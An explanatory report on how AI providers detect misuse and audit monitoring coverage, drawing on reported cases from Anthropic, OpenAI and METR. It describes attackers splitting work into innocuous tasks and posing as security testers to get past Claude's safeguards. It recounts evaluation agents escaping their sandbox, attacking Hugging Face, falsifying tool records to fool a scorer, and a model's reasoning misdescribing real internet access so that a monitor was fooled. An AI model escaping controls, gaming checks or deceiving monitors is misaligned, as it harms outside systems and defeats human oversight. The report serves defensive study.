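Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes intrusions by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group's software divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The software tracked the attack across sessions and selected the next task. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

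Other groups have since divided their work in similar ways. An Iranian actor used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to develop malware and phishing pages. Anthropic says Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the work into smaller tasks in later sessions.

Sometimes the missing information is outside the conversation. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like ordinary role play, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to what they thought was a person.

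Joining weak evidence can make it strong. Suppose a certain kind of session is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else, and one user in 100,000 is an attacker. One such session raises the probability to about 0.003%. Twelve independent sessions multiply the odds by

$$3^{12} = 531{,}441$$

and raise it to 84%. If the attacker spreads the sessions over twelve accounts and nobody connects them, each account stays at 0.003%.

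Real sessions are rarely independent. A security consultant with a legitimate contract could also produce twelve suspicious sessions, because they all belong to the same project. More sessions like these wouldn't help an investigator distinguish the consultant from an attacker. The investigator would need a different kind of evidence, such as confirmation that the company being tested had hired the consultant.

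### How to link records

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how the company linked accounts that it attributed to three Chinese AI developers. It used network addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies. Each kind of link can also mislead investigators:

| Link | Example from Anthropic's cases | How it can mislead |
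|---|---|---|
| Payment | Accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods | A stolen card leads to its owner |
| Network | A reseller of Claude access logged in through proxies shared with a banned group of accounts | Unrelated people use the same VPN |
| Timing | Accounts attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic | Honest companies also schedule jobs for the same hour |
| Content | A fake-news operation using 29 accounts requested stories in fixed batches | Many honest applications reuse a template |

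A single account can contain two people's activity. A French-speaking hacktivist collected API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid account, from companies that had exposed them by mistake. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys, so its requests were mixed with the companies' own. A company can check for this by comparing the provider's usage record with its own log and looking for requests it never sent.

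To link accounts by content, software can list every run of five consecutive words in two prompts, then divide the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across the two. A 50-word prompt has 46 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 41 of 51 distinct runs, or about 80%. Comparing every pair among 10 million prompts would take about 50 trillion comparisons, so the software first groups prompts by short fingerprints and compares only those in the same group. This method misses paraphrases, which require a comparison of meaning.

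The shop and its provider can each link events that the other can't. Suppose five customer accounts each get a £90 refund on the same card. No refund exceeds the shop's £100 limit, but the total is £450. The shop can link the refunds through its payment records, which the provider doesn't have. The provider can find the same unusual refund request in the traffic of several shops.

### Copying a model through its interface

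Distillation means training one model on the replies of another. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model's abilities by sending many questions and saving the replies. The questions can be harmless, in which case a monitor for dangerous content won't flag them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One example prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. An honest customer might send the same request, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

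Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reported this. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September were much larger. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, too few for any sensible usage limit to catch.

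Banning accounts one at a time doesn't stop such a network for long. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network before it acts, so that it can remove more of the network at once. However, copying may continue while investigators map the accounts.

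Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic says the exchanges collected in Alibaba's campaign contributed to three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, so it detected that campaign later in the process. The increase from 16 million exchanges to 151 million could reflect more copying, better detection or both. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports US export controls on AI chips. Its accusations rely largely on records only it holds, so outsiders should treat the attribution to particular companies as less certain than the existence of the campaigns.

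### How late detection came

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, when the group's sustained activity set off its alarms. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown. At its peak, the group's software made several requests a second, which is too fast for a person typing but normal for many legitimate agents.

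The cases from 2026 also show how much a group can accomplish before a ban:

| Activity | What the group had already done |
|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion | Used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations |
| Hacktivism against European political groups | Worked for a month on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Guided-weapons development in Yemen | Test-fired a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and built simulation software that works without Claude |
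| State surveillance in Mali | Installed the finished platform on local machines, where a ban has no effect |

These figures show that a team should judge its response by what the attacker could still do afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say when each group first triggered an alarm, so the figures don't measure how quickly the monitors reacted.

Attackers can also return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a service that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude, including virologists trying to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The operator returned within days. A provider therefore needs to keep some of the signals that linked the banned accounts and check new accounts against them.

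### What published cases leave out

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, and it could choose only from those it had found, so the report can't show how many operations went undetected. Some of the cases suggest that there were undetected operations. Anthropic began investigating two of the nine influence campaigns in the report after outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic also acknowledges that in one surveillance case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

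Developers could use such tips to estimate recall. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the developer's monitors had already flagged 12 of them, the rough estimate would be 60%. That estimate would be too high if outsiders and monitors both tend to find the most conspicuous operations. Even so, readers would learn more from it than from another list of successes. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators inside AI companies to check whether staff properly escalate and review alarms, at least for monitors of internal agents.

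### Privacy

Linked records reveal more about a person than separate ones. Someone might ask a model about a divorce in one conversation and about debts in another, without expecting anyone to combine them. Links based on network data are particularly risky for journalists and dissidents, who often use the same VPNs as attackers. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of abuse, and bans those that fail to provide it. This may deter resellers, but a dissident could have good reasons to refuse.

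Investigations also affect people who never agreed to the provider's terms. The Moonshot customers whose requests reached Claude thought they were using a different company's model. Some of those requests contained internal code and working passwords, and Anthropic's report describes several of these requests. The people who confided in the dating apps' personas were victims, and some had disclosed serious illness.

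The main argument for linking events across sessions is that some harm can't be found any other way. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant application that led to the investigation, but the service behind the application sent other traffic through an arrangement that kept no content. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires information about users and institutions, and some data retention. The case supports retention for this kind of work, but it is a weaker argument for keeping everyone's conversations, particularly because Anthropic found mostly ordinary civilian science when it examined 30 days of activity from institutions linked to adversarial states.

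Providers can also do some of the linking without exposing much content. To find accounts that share a card number or IP address, software can replace each one with a code calculated using a secret key. Analysts can then see that two codes match without learning the original number or address. If the codes were calculated without a key, someone could calculate the code for all of the about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and find which address produced a given code.

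For content, a model can write a short summary of each conversation without names or other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups with a minimum number of accounts. With a minimum of 50, the fake-news operation's 29 accounts would stay hidden unless enough other accounts were doing something similar. A minimum of ten would reveal the group but also make it easier to identify people with rare interests or illnesses. The summaries might also omit the detail that makes a campaign recognisable.

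A sensible compromise is to link accounts by coded identifiers and summaries first, and to let investigators open conversations only when several independent signals agree. The shop, for example, already keeps card and order records, so it can search those for repeated refund claims and open the conversations only when claims from supposedly different customers lead to the same card.

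## Checking that monitoring covers all the traffic

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help with calls that never reach the monitor. Coverage is the share of relevant traffic that passes through a working monitor, and the recall a team measures in tests applies only to that share. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls it examines but examines only half of all harmful calls, it catches 45% of the total. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed coverage gaps that had lasted for months.

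### The audit

A coverage audit compares two lists that should match: the calls a model answered and the calls a monitor examined.

1. Count every call at the inference servers, the machines that run the model.
2. Match each call to a monitor's record by a shared identifier, and list the calls that have no record.
3. Calculate coverage separately for each type of traffic.
4. Send harmless planted cases through every path that can reach the model.
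5. Follow the resulting flags until a reviewer acts on them.
6. Repeat the audit after each configuration change.

Calls should be counted at the servers, because every call reaches them however it was started. A count taken inside a coding tool misses agents that run without the tool. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, the monitoring didn't cover traffic from outside Claude Code and missed all sub-agent calls.

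Even the servers' count misses any copy of the model that a person or an agent runs on other machines. To look for such a copy, the auditor can compare the computing time the company's chips used with the time the counted calls should have taken. METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track this.

A record counts as a match only if the monitor finished checking the whole call. The auditor should also list each deliberate exemption and the name of the person who approved it.

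The shop can compare its monitor's records with its provider's usage records, since it can't count calls at the provider's servers. If the provider lists 9,000 calls for one day and the monitor has records of 8,400, the monitor missed the other 600. The timestamps of the missing calls might lead to a nightly job for summarising customer notes that nobody had thought to connect to the monitor.

### A day with a million calls

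Suppose a developer's internal models answer 1,000,000 calls in a day:

| Type of traffic | Calls | Coverage | Unmonitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 700,000 | 99.9% | 700 |
| Staff chats | 250,000 | 100% | 0 |
| Evaluations | 50,000 | 0% | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 94.9% | 50,700 |

The developer could truthfully report 94.9% coverage, or 99.9% for its coding agents, while examining none of its evaluations. Evaluations are often the riskiest work because the models run with fewer safeguards. Anthropic also notes that cybersecurity evaluations favour models that persistently probe their surroundings and work around obstacles.

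Suppose one in a million coding or chat calls is dangerous, and one in 10,000 evaluation calls is. The developer should then expect 5.95 dangerous calls a day, including five in evaluations. Its monitors would examine 0.95 of the 5.95, or 16%. Raising coding coverage to 100% would barely change that figure, while monitoring half the evaluations would raise it to 58%.

Coverage per call can also overstate how complete an agent's records are. If monitors miss 0.1% of calls at random, they have an 18% chance of missing at least one call in a run of 200. The auditor should therefore also report the share of runs that monitors examined in full.

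### Planted cases, flags and repeat checks

A planted case is a harmless run that contains something the monitor should flag. For example, an agent might open a file labelled as a password list that actually contains random text. The auditor sends such cases through the coding tool, sub-agents, scheduled scripts, contractor platforms, evaluations and training environments, including those that outside partners run. If a case leaves no monitoring record, the path it took lacks coverage. If it leaves a record but no flag, the monitor ran but missed it, which is a recall problem.

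If monitoring misses 10% of the traffic on a path, 30 planted cases have a 96% chance of revealing the gap. If it misses only 0.1%, finding the gap with similar confidence would take about 3,000 cases. Planted cases are therefore good for finding paths with no monitoring, but counting calls is better for finding small gaps.

Reviewers shouldn't know which flags come from planted cases. The auditor can then measure how long each planted case waits for review and whether a filter discards it first. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the stages where software summarises flagged records and people review them. Anthropic has also occasionally changed its filters without measuring the effect on recall.

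A reviewer may also misjudge the flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The last step, repetition, is necessary because gaps can open unintentionally. OpenAI observes that security gaps often result from human error or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. Software can do the count and the matching every day, and the team can send new planted cases whenever it adds a model, tool, partner or filter.

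### The evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents left less than 0.1% of coding traffic unexamined. But the company's reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI says its monitoring of reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads.

The ExploitGym evaluation tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among these 198.

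The agents communicated through an internal server that supplied software packages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

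OpenAI had received several warnings before it connected its agents to the attack:

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the server in unintended ways |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research environment | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
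| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's failure | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, shut it down and added protections, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of internal identities | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. In early July, OpenAI's incident response leaders still didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

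OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also ran the reviewer it offers to coding customers on some of the agents' records, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. These results suggest that OpenAI already had a monitor that could detect the problem and wasn't using it where it was needed. But OpenAI made both assessments after it knew what had happened. Staff had also investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and let the evaluations continue or resume, so an earlier alert might not have prevented the attack.

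OpenAI has since extended reasoning monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the 27 June decision more directly than the wider coverage does. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and building tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type.

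### Missing and falsified records

Monitoring also fails if the transcript leaves out part of what the agent did. To check for gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Some of the rest was missing because the agents' computing environments had reset, and some transcripts had ended early. With a sample of 100, the estimate is uncertain by several percentage points.

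An auditor can use the same method on ordinary days. The auditor picks actions at random from a log that agents can't edit, such as the network gateway's, and looks for each one in the transcripts the monitor received. Matching call identifiers alone wouldn't find actions missing from a transcript, because a call can have a monitoring record even when its transcript is incomplete.

METR and Redwood Research found falsified tool records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. All of them were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents hoped to fool ExploitGym's automated scorer, and METR saw no sign in the agents' reasoning that they meant to deceive people. METR's classifier missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher, and METR can't rule out subtler falsification.

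OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. But METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received, but OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain the discrepancy. An assessor could resolve it by comparing one of the falsified transcripts with the monitor's copy of the same run.

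### One setting that disabled both blocking and logging

According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

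A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. The monitoring system therefore raised no alarms about the affected traffic, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that nothing was wrong. This traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a count at the servers would have shown many calls with no matching record. Developers should control blocking and logging with separate settings, and should treat a sudden drop in the number of monitoring records as an alarm.

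The Next Web doesn't report how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic closed off that access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but it had been open for several weeks.

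To find out whether anyone had misused the unfiltered models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and 378 came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

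This is reassuring, though how much depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The search was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. If Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days, it could not have checked most of the period.

Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because its earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms. It now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about.

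### Anthropic's search for evaluation incidents

Anthropic had a comparable gap in how it monitored its evaluations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Coverage was weakest for evaluations run in outside partners' environments. In exercises built by one such partner, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models broke into real systems while trying to complete the exercises.

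The Office of Rep. Casar points out that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The earliest case Anthropic then knew of dated from April. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, cites this delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. The delay is good evidence about how well Anthropic monitored its evaluations, but weaker evidence about its monitoring of internal coding agents, which it watched more closely.

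Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

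Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from other evaluations, training environments and sub-agents. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known cases is a useful but small check, since a search that misses 40% of incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. The first stage could also overlook harm that left no sign of internet access. The wider search is still a large improvement because it no longer depends on Anthropic's belief about which evaluations could go online.

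The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A monitor running during that work would have had many chances to intervene. A random 1% sample of runs taken afterwards would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of the seven.

Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents:

- Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the behaviour.
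- The cyber classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.
- The classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of those three.
- New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning caught the others but missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5.

In the missed incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Its reasoning repeatedly and wrongly described the internet it had reached as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Running that monitor on all traffic would not have been enough to catch the incident. A planted case could test for the same weakness by pairing a forbidden action with a false but plausible excuse.

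During evaluations, Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks partners that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment has no internet access by default. It asks them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network use throughout. Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for one outside the exercise.

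Each prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no connection. The model can then obey the limit even if the environment is misconfigured. Anthropic has resumed external cyber evaluations under these practices. It still has to check that its partners follow them, since its coverage was weakest in their environments.

### What assessors inside a company can check

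Charnock and colleagues list what the evaluators they propose placing inside companies could examine:

| Subject | What assessors could do |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Send agent traffic through the live system, read the rules that assign traffic to strong or weak monitors, and test the company's coverage figures |
| Accuracy | Attack the live monitors, re-examine a sample of flags, and test the company's reported catch rates |
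| Escalation and review | Count the flags that filters discard, measure how long the rest wait, and read how staff handled earlier incidents |

Some gaps in monitoring are hard to find from outside. During a March test at Anthropic, METR's assessor found that the system for identifying the source of traffic could misclassify an internal agent's calls, making those calls much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

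Preparing records for an assessor can also reveal gaps before the assessor finds any. Anthropic discovered that evaluation transcripts were missing because it had to prepare a complete set for someone else. Companies therefore have a practical reason to produce their full list of calls and monitoring records for assessors regularly, even if they expect no problems.

### The limits of the first two assessments

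The three-week assessment at Anthropic covered only part of the company's internal monitoring. In its account, METR doesn't mention any test of whether flags reached a reviewer. The assessment was a good test of weaknesses in particular monitors, but it didn't establish what share of all internal traffic those monitors covered. Developers don't currently disclose that share.

The assessment at OpenAI was a six-day incident investigation by three people. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the warnings in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. Outsiders therefore still have not confirmed most of OpenAI's account of how its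 monitoring failed.

The investigators also couldn't run the internal model responsible for most of the attack or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data from the company. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion, and later added 1,196 that it had found by searching for use of the message board. The larger set substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. An assessor who checks coverage needs the complete list of runs, because a selection can leave out the runs that the company's monitors missed.

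The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had taken part in the attack. METR didn't find the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the engagement. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. As in its earlier risk report, METR acknowledges that concern for its relations with companies influenced some decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

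According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to have enough access for thorough investigations, which means running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR's new agreement with Anthropic grants some of this access. METR has eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with the option of an extension, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

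Investigators can do much more in eight weeks than in six days, but monitoring can change the week after they leave. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, which would let evaluators test whether repairs still work after the company changes its models and tools.
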